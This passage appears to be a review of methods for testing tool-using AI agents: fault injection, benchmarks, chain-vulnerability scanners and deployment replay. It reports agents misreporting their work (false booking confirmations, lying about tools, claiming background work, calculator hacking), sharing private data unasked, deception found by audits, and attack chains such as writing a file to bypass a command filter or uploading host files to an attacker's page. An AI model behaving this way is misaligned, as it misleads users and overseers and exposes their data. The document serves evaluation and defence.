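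The scorer also detects only the failures its author thought of. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, a scorer that checked only whether $2,000 had arrived would have counted the split payment as a success. A few runs of each task will miss most rare failures.

Another weakness of public tasks, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that models trained after the tasks' release may have seen them. Taking tasks from real requests, as Netflix did, avoids much of this problem and better reflects what users want. However, past requests come from people using the old tools, so when a developer adds an email sender, the logs contain no examples of what users will ask the agent to send.

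## Tests that make a tool fail on purpose

The comparisons of tool sets mostly used tools that worked. Real tools sometimes time out, return old data or report success when nothing has happened. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Fault injection means causing them deliberately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of causing failures in live online services to a Netflix project called the Simian Army. Researchers now use similar methods on agents.

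### Changing one tool result

A basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a task that the agent completes correctly when all its tools work.
2. Run the task and save every tool result.
3. Run it again with one result changed, for example by replacing a search result with a timeout. Whenever the agent repeats a call from the first run, give it the saved result.
4. Find the first point where the two traces differ, and judge what the agent did from there.

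Saving the results stops other changes, such as a new price on a website, from affecting the comparison. This control weakens once the agent makes a call it didn't make in the first run, because that call has no saved result. Chance can also affect the comparison. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will fail about one faulted run in ten even if the fault has no effect, so the developer should repeat both the clean run and the faulted one.

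Faults can be open or silent. An open fault produces a sign that ordinary software can detect, such as a timeout, an error code or a denied permission. A silent fault, like the false "refund issued" message, looks like a normal result, so only its content or a check with another tool can reveal it.

### Testing a developer's own agent

Most fault-injection studies test models on tasks and tools that the researchers chose. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a free program that lets developers run the same kind of test on their own agents. The developer connects an MCP server and chooses a model, a task, a fault and the tool call to change. The program then shows the clean and faulted runs side by side. The developer can add a fix, such as an automatic retry, and run the task a third time with the same fault. The clean run makes real tool calls, so the program is meant for servers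 that only read data or run in a sandbox.

AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Mazumder and Lia tried them on five agents built from four models. A run passes if the agent handles the fault honestly, so an agent that reports a timeout passes even if it doesn't finish the task. The table gives the average across the five agents for the eight faults that involve no attack.

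| Fault | What the tool returns | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No result in time | 8.6 |
| Server error | An error message | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | A refusal | 8.8 |
| Changed format | A result with a renamed or missing field | 10.0 |
| Stale data | An out-of-date value | 5.0 |
| Contradiction | A value that conflicts with another tool's | 5.2 |
| Wrong answer | The answer to a different question | 4.6 |
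| Silent empty result | Nothing, and no error | 4.2 |

The silent faults in the last four rows caused by far the most trouble. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Total scores ranged from 77 for Llama 3.3 70B to 105 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent scenarios themselves but adapted most of the open ones from another benchmark, so part of the gap between silent and open faults may come from harder scenarios. They suggest treating the result as a hypothesis.

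Of several fixes tried on Llama, automatic retries raised its passes from 3 to 10 for both timeouts and refused permissions, but did not help with stale data. The gain for refused permissions is unrealistic because AgentCheck changes only one call, so a retry gets the real result. A service that refuses permission will usually refuse again, so developers should also test faults that persist.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Without any fix, Llama passed 8 of the 10 server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only 5 in the experiment on fixes. The fixes may interfere with each other, since Llama passed all 10 timeout scenarios with retries alone but only 6 with every fix switched on.

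### How readily agents accept bad results

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added common disruptions, taken from logs of real conversations with agents, to existing benchmarks. Some came from tools, such as failed calls and incomplete results, and others from users, such as contradictory instructions. Across 24 models and settings, the disruptions reduced scores by about a fifth on average. GPT-5.2's success rate on customer-service tasks fell from 81% to 61% with faulty tools and to 72% with confusing users. The conditions were harsh because the researchers had tuned the disruptions to harm the performance of one strong model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

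In AgentNoiseBench, failed calls did more damage than wrong or incomplete results, the reverse of AgentCheck's ranking. The two studies measured different things. An agent that honestly reports a timeout passes in AgentCheck, but in AgentNoiseBench it still has to complete the task. Developers need both scores because an agent can report every fault honestly and still be of little use.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked only at silent faults. They gave 14 models false results from three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. In the search test, the results might name Olaf Scholz, the former chancellor, as Germany's current chancellor. The researchers measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's answer, and how often this happened on questions the model had answered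 correctly without the tool.

| Tool | False content in the answer | Same, where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, but stronger ones also had trouble. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each accepted about half of the false answers.

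Some of this trust is reasonable. A model's knowledge of who holds an office may be out of date, and people give it a search tool for that reason. It's harder to excuse agents for accepting false arithmetic results, or for accepting an answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, as they did in 12.6% of search runs. When agents accepted false search or arithmetic results, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning about the conflict. Two Qwen models had noted a conflict in their reasoning in about nine out of ten such arithmetic runs, and in most they had written down the correct value.

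False results did more damage when a task needed two tools. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. The models solved over 98% of the tasks when the tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

A single bad result may do less harm if the agent has other sources. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered one tool result in each run. The agent recovered in most runs, often without acknowledging the error. To interpret a failure, a tester therefore needs to know what other evidence the agent saw and when.

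### What the agent had seen before it acted

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 120 cases built from the airline and shop tasks in tau-bench, with 30 cases for each of four silent faults. One fault changes the date of a return flight, another changes the recorded payment type, and a third swaps an option on an ordered item, such as its colour. The fourth blocks a change to a booking but reports that it succeeded. The researchers kept a case only if the agent could use its normal tools to see evidence against the false information before relying on it.

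The tests covered five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two models from DeepSeek. Each model faced a fault only on tasks it had already solved without one. Three of the models attempted each case three times, for 1,191 runs in all, but the main results use only the first attempt.

#### The booking that never changed

Suppose a customer asks the agent to move them to another flight. The agent calls the booking tool, which returns "status: success" but leaves the reservation unchanged. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In another, the agent looks up the reservation first, finds the old flight, and still tells the customer that it has changed. The message is false both times, but in the first run the agent sent it before checking, and in the second it ignored what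 the check had found.

He and colleagues ran 141 first attempts at this kind of task, and the agent acted on the false report in 101 of them. Their figures for each model let readers divide the runs by when the agent saw the unchanged booking.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Acted on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
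| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

A false success report misled these agents in 72% of runs, but they acted against contrary evidence they had already seen less often. They saw such evidence in time to avoid the mistake in 57 runs, and were still misled in 17 of those (30%). In another 27 misled runs, the evidence appeared too late to prevent the mistake, so those runs don't count as ignoring it.

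In 84 runs, the agent hadn't looked before it acted, so a developer could fix the problem by making it check the booking. In the other 17, it had checked and still got the answer wrong, so those need a different fix. The 84 may not be failures of the agent at all, since a booking system's success message is normally reliable. An extra check after every change takes time, but for a flight it's probably worth it.

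GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and made the false claim once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and made the claim every time. The difference between the table's rows therefore partly reflects differences between models, and He and colleagues don't treat it as proof of cause and effect.

A paired experiment with four of the models gives better evidence that the interface matters. The researchers removed a cue that had led agents to reread the booking. With the cue, agents saw the evidence in time in 54 of 115 runs and acted on the false report in 76. Without it, they never saw the evidence in time and acted on the false report in all 115 runs. Because the models and the fault were the same, a benchmark score of this kind partly measures how much the tools encourage checking.

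#### Evidence in plain view

Agents sometimes accepted an error even when the same tool result contained the evidence against it. In the return-date cases, the result showed a return flight dated before the outbound flight, and the agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs. In the payment-type cases, where the evidence was also in the same result, they accepted the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs. An agent may need to compare two fields to notice such a mistake, and the task may never prompt it to do so.

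An agent's final statement is also a poor guide to whether it made the error. The agent had dropped the false claim by the end of 26 of the 27 booking runs in which the evidence came late, but was still repeating it at the end of 14 of the 17 in which the evidence came in time. Even if the agent corrects the claim, that doesn't undo earlier actions, such as cancelling the customer's hotel because of the supposed new flight.

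### Whether automatic judges can find the error

He and colleagues needed people to read traces and mark the step at which the agent first relied on the false information. Three reviewers independently read 120 faulted traces. All three found such a step in 86 of the traces, and they chose the same step in 84 of those. A fourth person settled disagreements.

The researchers then tested whether programs could do this. A language model that read only the trace, the tool definitions and the airline's or shop's rules found the exact step in 34% of the runs where the agent had relied on the fault. Giving the model a description of the injected fault and the evidence against it raised this to 49%. The best result on the full set was 51%, from an adapted version of AgentRx, a program for diagnosing failed runs.

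The judges were better at deciding whether the agent had relied on the fault at all, but they often mistook the presence of a fault for reliance on it. AgentRx wrongly blamed the agent in 16 of the 30 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information. When the agent did rely on the fault, AgentRx detected at least 90% of cases if the agent had seen contrary evidence, but only 9% if it had not. Without such evidence, a trace in which a tool reports success and the agent repeats the report looks like a normal run.

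Other studies find that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the question it is asked and the instructions it is given. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt with human ratings. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Mazumder and Lia's judge scored between 0.69 and 0.87 on simpler questions, such as whether the agent had told the user it was uncertain, and their two human raters agreed with each other about as well.

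A fault-injection test often doesn't need a judge for the main verdict, because the developer knows which result was false and a short program can check whether the agent's later calls or final answer used it. If the fault blocks a booking change, the program can compare the real booking with what the agent told the customer. People can then read the failed traces to find where the agent went wrong.

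### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

An injection test measures how often an agent mishandles a fault once it occurs. To estimate the harm in use, a developer also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If a booking tool falsely reports success once in 10,000 changes and the agent passes the error on to the customer 72% of the time, about 7 customers in 100,000 get a false confirmation. If the tool falsely reports success once in 100 changes, 720 do.

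Public records show that real tools fail silently. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, read reports of 833 confirmed faults in MCP servers. The largest group, at 23.0%, involved how servers declared tools, ran them or returned their results. This group included success messages sent after a tool had failed. The false booking confirmation is therefore a realistic kind of failure, but the study can't show how often such messages occur because it counted reported bugs, not tool calls.

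False success may still get more attention in benchmarks than it deserves. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 silent failures, confirmed by hand, in 15 scientific tools. Missing data was the most common problem, with 38 instances, followed by faulty searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. Only four involved error handling or false success. In a typical silent failure, a database would return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent would describe them as the complete set. The researchers chose tools whose documentation already suggested problems, and most of them look up data, so they have little opportunity to report a false booking or payment. For agents that mainly search databases, though, an incomplete result is probably a better first test than a wrong one.

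Tests that change one result at a time also don't reproduce the effects of wrong settings. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that faults in the setup of servers, tools and host applications were the most common. If an agent were connected by mistake to last year's customer database, for example, every answer it got would be well-formed but drawn from the wrong data.

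Test tools can also have unplanned faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked 34 tools that change records in four agent benchmarks and found seven defects. If a tool is already broken in the clean run, comparing it with the faulted run means little. Developers should check the test tools first, then inject the faults that appear in their own logs and bug reports.

### What to change after a failed test

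Retrying a call after an open fault is safe only if repeating the call does no harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the reply gets lost. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three mistakes the agent could then make. Paying again could pay the invoice twice, assuming the payment went through could leave it unpaid, and issuing a refund to be safe could return money that never left the account. The agent's software needs either a way to check the payment's status with the payment service or a guarantee that the service will ignore a repeated request. MCP's standard labels can't fully express either, so the developer has to consult the tool's documentation or test the tool.

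Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how well such protections handle crashes and repeated requests. The full version of Xu's software gave each action a permanent identifier, which the receiving system used to reject repeats, and checked that system's records after a crash. Across 200 runs with a crash or a repeated request, it never carried out an action twice, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Identifiers alone also prevented repeats, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, software without the records check couldn't tell whether the action had happened.

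With full protection, the software handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its own record of an action. Xu used a small test database that honoured the identifiers, and the thousands of runs came from only 24 constructed cases, so the results show that the design can work but not how it would perform with a real payment service.

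Catching silent faults requires checking the content of a tool's results. After a booking change, the agent's software can read the booking back and put the result in the prompt before the model replies, so the check doesn't depend on the model to start it. The software can catch stale data by comparing a result's date with a limit set by the developer. Tool makers can help by validating inputs and by using MCP's error flag when a tool fails, as Owotogbe and colleagues recommend. But the agent's developer can't rely on the flag alone, because Microsoft found many unflagged errors in public servers.

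Instructions to the model are easier to add but less effective. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls, acceptance of false arithmetic fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, but acceptance of false search results fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%. Labelling the false search results as unreliable and telling the models to consider the label reduced acceptance to 70.3%.

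After any fix, the developer should repeat both the faulted run and the clean one, because an agent that rejects bad results more often may also start to reject good ones. Yang and colleagues also tested an instruction to compare tool results with what the models already knew. It reduced acceptance of false search results further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. If false results are rare, that instruction would cause more wrong answers than it prevented.

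## Automated searches for dangerous tool sequences

A fault-injection test starts with a task and a fault that the developer has thought of. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of tools, and even a careful manual hazard analysis will miss some dangerous sequences. Several research groups have therefore written programs that go through an agent's tools, list the sequences that could do harm and test some of them.

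### Sources and sinks

These programs use two concepts from the analysis of ordinary software. A source is a point where untrusted data enters, such as a web page or a stranger's email. A sink is an operation where that data can do damage, for example by running as code or changing a database. The program looks for paths that data could take from a source to a sink.

In the bad-patch example from Wu and colleagues, the web search is the source and the tool that runs the file is the sink. A program can find the path by working backwards:

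1. The run tool executes whatever is in the file it receives.
2. The save tool can create that file with any content.
3. The download tool can supply the content from any web address.
4. The search tool can supply the address, and anyone may have written the page it leads to.

Since each call suits the request, a reviewer can see the danger only by knowing where the file's content came from.

Conventional code analysis would probably miss this path because it follows data through a program by tracing function calls, and no tool here calls another. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool rejects dangerous commands but doesn't check the contents of a file that a command runs, so writing a file first gets around the restriction. An analyser with the complete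 source code of both tools would still find no connection between them, because the model or the user creates it at run time by calling the tools in that order.

### SCAN-MCP

Zha and colleagues built a program, SCAN-MCP, to reconstruct these missing connections. It first finds the code behind each of a server's tools. A language model then lists each tool's sources and sinks and checks, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second or make it possible for the second to run. SCAN-MCP records each such connection as an arrow in a graph.

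Ordinary code then searches the graph for paths of up to four tools. A path must begin with untrusted input, end at a sink and pass data along at least one arrow. For each path that remains, the model drafts a test and names an effect to look for, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts this as a report, which becomes a confirmed finding only when a person runs the test on an isolated machine and sees the effect.

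The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. The researchers tried to confirm all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124 (105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains).

The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. None of the 20 sampled chain reports came from a server with 50 or more tools, though those servers produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection, so the high confirmation rate for chains may not hold for large servers.

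Zha and colleagues also ran a control that most studies of tool combinations lack. For each of the 19 confirmed chains, they restored the same starting state and tried the last tool alone with various inputs. This never reproduced the harmful effect. A developer who had tested only that tool in this way would have passed it, so this is good evidence that the failures come from the combination. But the control doesn't show that every tool in a chain was necessary. Nine of the 20 sampled chain reports involved three or four tools, and a shorter chain might have worked in some of them.

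People made the tool calls in these tests, so the results also don't show how often a model would make the same calls.

One confirmed chain involved a widely used server for controlling a web browser. Opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file are ordinary browser actions, but together they sent a file from the host machine to a page an attacker controlled. It can be unclear who should fix a failure that comes from a combination of tools, and the server's maintainers initially said the problem was out of scope. About two weeks later, they changed how the server handles uploads.

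SCAN-MCP looks only for chains within a single server, so it would not find a leak from one company's mailbox search through another company's web reader. This kind of combination is the hardest for a plugin maker to test.

### ChainFuzzer

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Wu and colleagues built ChainFuzzer, which applies this idea to whole chains of tool calls and has the agent itself make the calls. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, using GPT-5.1 as the model in each.

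ChainFuzzer found that 199 of the applications' 998 tools contained a dangerous operation, or sink, that the tool's input could reach. It built 2,388 chains by working back from these tools, and a language model discarded sequences that no realistic task would need. The researchers checked 200 of the chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

For each chain, a language model then writes a request meant to lead the agent through the tools in order. If the agent strays, the program compares the trace with the intended chain and edits the request near the point where they diverge. For example, it might add a step to create a file that a later tool needs. The program repeats this until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.

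In tests on 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the original requests and in 95% with the repaired ones. A developer who tries each chain with one plausible request may therefore record many chains as safe when the agent never completed them.

ChainFuzzer produced reliable requests for 2,213 chains. It then placed harmful test input in the user's message or in outside content and checked what happened at the sink. It confirmed 365 findings in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the findings needed several tools.

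The findings show what the tools allow, but they are weak evidence about how often GPT-5.1 would cause harm in normal use. The requests spelled out the steps, and ChainFuzzer kept trying when the model refused. In 225 cases the harmful input came from the user, which is a serious problem if the agent runs on a company's server but much less serious if it runs on the user's own computer. In the other 140, it came from outside content, as with the bad patch. For the 121 findings involving operating-system commands, the oracle checked only whether the harmful input reached the command, not whether it caused damage.

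#### Why the two studies' figures differ

Chains account for 83% of ChainFuzzer's findings but only 31% of SCAN-MCP's reports. These percentages don't show that chains are a bigger problem in agent applications than in MCP servers, because ChainFuzzer's figure covers confirmed findings, while most of SCAN-MCP's reports are unconfirmed. The applications also averaged 50 tools each, while most of the servers had fewer than ten, and the number of possible chains grows much faster than the number of tools.

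ChainFuzzer also built about 12 chains for every tool with a sink, so one weak tool could appear in several multi-tool findings. Wu and colleagues don't report a control with the last tool alone, so some of the 302 findings might occur without the rest of the chain. The share of chains in SCAN-MCP's reports also varied, from 31% overall to 13% in the sample of 100 servers.

### Leaks without an attacker

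The same kind of search can find chains in which an agent mistakenly shares too much data. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats any tool that returns the user's data as a source and any tool that shows data to someone else as a sink. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent also emails the auditor the card number and security code. Both tools work correctly, as in the medical appointment example from Doshi and colleagues.

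AgentRaft generated requests for chains of this kind in five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code. In 759 (32%) of the 2,337 tests that completed their chain, the agent sent data that the user had not asked it to share and the task did not require. The tests deliberately connected private data to an outside recipient, so the leak rate for everyday requests is probably lower. A panel of language models classified which data the task required. In a separate evaluation on agents built for the study, 92% of AgentRaft's reports were correct.

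In the same evaluation, AgentRaft used a map of the tools to generate 150 requests, which covered 99% of the chains known to leak. Requests written without the map covered less than 20%, even after 300 attempts.

### Faults in single tools and in the software around them

Looking for faults in each tool before testing chains makes sense, because a tool that is unsafe alone will also make many chains unsafe. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) describes a program that fuzzes tools one at a time and uses their descriptions to decide what counts as a failure. If a tool's description limits it to reading files in its workspace, the program tracks which files the tool opens and reports any outside the workspace. Conventional fuzzers, which look for crashes, would miss this because the tool returns a normal result.

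ToFu spent a minute on each tool it could reach on 273 MCP servers and much longer on a few. It reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs on 118 servers. In 115 of these bugs, the tool repeated unsafe input unchanged in its output, which may do no harm until another program displays or uses it.

ToFu can't find bugs that depend on an earlier call. For example, a fault in deleting a record may appear only after another tool has created the record. Ananto and colleagues describe finding useful call sequences in large tool collections as an open problem. ChainFuzzer solves part of this problem by following data that one tool saves and another reads, but it covers only chains that end in one of five kinds of attack, such as running code or altering a database query. Neither program checks whether an agent has refunded a customer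 twice, which might involve only valid database updates.

The software that connects the model to its tools can also be faulty. *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used a program to search three widely used frameworks for building agents, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, and found 40 new bugs. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26. Thirty-two of the 40 were silent failures, in which the code returned a wrong result without raising an error.

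Only four of the bugs were in code that interprets tool calls and outputs, but others could affect which tools an agent chooses. In one, a LlamaIndex store kept duplicates of the same fact. The researchers found a real agent that used this store for information about its tools, so duplicates could have biased its choices. LogicHunter is also poorly suited to finding bugs that involve several functions or outside data, which leaves much the same gap as ToFu.

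#### Checking for common mistakes

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tests for six common developer mistakes. A tester can find four of them by examining a server's tool definitions and safeguards. These include letting the model enter any recipient for a message and failing to check risky inputs on the server. The tester needs a trace of the run to confirm the other two, which are forwarding one tool's output to another without proper limits and letting text in an image determine what a tool does.

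The researchers wrote three small servers with deliberate mistakes and then corrected them, adding an average of 27 lines of code to each server. The corrections cleared all 29 problems their code checker had found. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency workflow and from 33% to zero in the email workflow, but rose from 8% to 25% in the document workflow. Hao and Tan list only 36 runs for each comparison, so the rise could be due to chance. Even so, a developer who relied on the code checker's clean result would not have known that attacks still worked in two of the three workflows.

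These experiments used older OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 mini, so the attack rates say little about current ones.

### False alarms and missed problems

A search that produces thousands of reports is of little use if most are wrong. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) found 23,866 potentially dangerous operations in 67 agent projects, and some evidence of a path from a source for 41% of them. Cui separately tried to reproduce 22 suspicious behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure, but existing safeguards made the other 20 harmless under the conditions tested. The 22 cases weren't a random sample, but they show why a dangerous operation in the code is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

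Zha and colleagues compared several programs on their sample of 100 servers. The table shows how many of each program's reports they could confirm.

| Program | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a rule-based code checker | 27 of 141 | No reports |
| AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent | 70 of 191 | No reports |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 0 of 2 | No reports |
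| A language model reading the code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters | 141 of 423 | 27 of 96 |

SCAN-MCP's filters discard reports with too little evidence in the code. Without the filters, it produced 369 more reports, of which 44 described real problems, so a reviewer would have to check about eight more reports for each additional problem found. That could be well worth it for a developer about to release an agent that can make payments, but it would be a poor use of time for someone scanning thousands of servers.

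The table also shows that SCAN-MCP, with its filters on, missed at least 44 of 168 known problems, or 26%. AI-Infra-Guard also found 43 single-tool problems that SCAN-MCP had not. A server with no reports may therefore still be unsafe, and it helps to run more than one scanner.

Security scanners often give conflicting results, so whether a skill passes depends heavily on which scanner its user trusts. *After the Party* (2026), which examines a registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, reports that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings that all three covered.

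Automatic judges can remove many false alarms if they can investigate the failures. When Long and colleagues checked 1,000 failed tests of agent frameworks by hand, only 28 revealed real bugs. LogicHunter's judge can read the documentation, inspect the framework's code and run experiments, and it reports a bug only when four separate sessions agree. It found 72% of the real bugs, and 91% of its reports were correct, compared with 29% for the best judge that could only read the material it received.

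Requiring four sessions to agree makes LogicHunter's judge miss more real bugs. Without this requirement, the judge found 86% of the real bugs, but only 67% of its reports were correct.

### Cost and access to source code

The computing costs are modest. Zha and colleagues estimate that finding the code behind all 90,200 tools would cost $631 in model fees and take 10.5 days on one machine. Judging whether one tool can feed another costs about $0.0004, so checking all 999,000 ordered pairs of 1,000 tools would cost about $410 and take five days. ChainFuzzer, which also has to run the agent, took an average of 3.4 hours and six million tokens per application. Labor will probably cost more than computing, because someone has to set up the servers and confirm the reports.

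Both SCAN-MCP and ChainFuzzer need the tools' source code, which a company usually can't get for a server that someone else hosts. A scanner that uses only the list of tools and their descriptions is a poor substitute. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Cisco scanner of this kind flagged 15.9% of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. ToFu can test a tool from outside, but on Python servers it reported 107 possible bugs this way, compared with 169 when it could observe the tool's internal operations.

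Many tools are hard to run even with the source code. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 projects that offered tools and could run at least one tool successfully in only 273. Many of the others failed to build or start, or needed a login or an outside service. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), which also tests real MCP servers, reports similar obstacles. Tools that need a login are therefore likely to get less testing, as in Microsoft's survey.

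Developers can provide test accounts for their own tools, but they should run these searches in a sandbox. During ToFu's tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started processes without limit.

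## Tests with simulated tools and replayed conversations

Simulating the tools lets a developer test an agent without deleting real files or needing logins. A second language model reads each tool's description and writes a result that the tool might have returned. If the agent calls an email sender, it gets a confirmation, but no email goes out. To add a bank or a hospital's records system to the test, the developer only has to write a new description, without setting up a server or test account.

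*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024), by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, introduced ToolEmu, an early program of this kind. One language model simulates the tools and another grades the run. In a variant, the simulator also steers the agent towards risky situations. For example, if a user asks an agent to clear out old backups, an ordinary simulator might return a list of duplicates, while the steering simulator might add the only copy of the company's accounts to that list. Steering finds failures faster, but the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

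A simulator that works only from tool descriptions will miss whatever they leave out. It is unlikely to return half a million tokens, or an error without the error flag, though Microsoft found both in real MCP servers. It can also invent a result the real tool would never give, so the agent's failure may be impossible in practice. It also has to stay consistent over a long run, so that a booking the agent cancels at step three doesn't reappear at step nine. Someone therefore has to check whether the failures could happen with the real tools.

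### Programs that invent the whole scenario

Newer programs generate the situation as well as the tool results. Anthropic released one called Petri as free software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tester writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a coding agent will cheat on a test it can't pass. An auditor model then writes the agent's system message, defines its tools, and plays the user and the tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

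Petri's first tests covered 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. A model without tools can only recommend reporting someone, but a model with an email tool can send the report itself. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests look less like tests.

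Anthropic designed Petri to study the tendencies of models, so a standard run reveals little about one developer's combination of tools. But in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system messages, tool definitions and code, and Petri now includes this option. A developer could add the definitions of its own mailbox search and web reader, and have the auditor look for a leak between them without putting any mail at risk.

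Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that uses the model's actual system message and surrounding software, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. That could help catch the faults between model and harness that Xiong and colleagues found developers rarely test for.

### Replaying real conversations

An invented scenario depends on what the tester or the auditor model thinks of. OpenAI has instead used its customers' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

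1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use those rates as the forecast.
5. After release, measure the same kinds in real use and compare.

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and its software first removed identifying information. It left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, developers' use through the API and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. This left about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts therefore cover personal use of ChatGPT much better than a company's agent working on the company's files.

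#### How well the forecasts matched

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the researchers also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases. Across all these releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases might mean 10 actual cases. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for four kinds of misbehaviour that involve tools or false reports about the model's work.

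| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, to about one response in 480, and the replay predicted nearly all of the increase.

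Calculator hacking is a good example of an emergent failure. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The browser works properly, and a model without one can't make this false claim. The replay predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The model was the same and the users' messages came from the right period, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that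 software.

The researchers also found that a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. This is limited evidence that replay would catch other new kinds of misbehaviour, because the analysis was done afterwards and calculator hacking was the only new kind they knew of in the period.

Overall, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which developers most need to know about before a release, coming closer for 8 of 11. Over three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes this large in disallowed content, such as hate speech, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts got 7 right.

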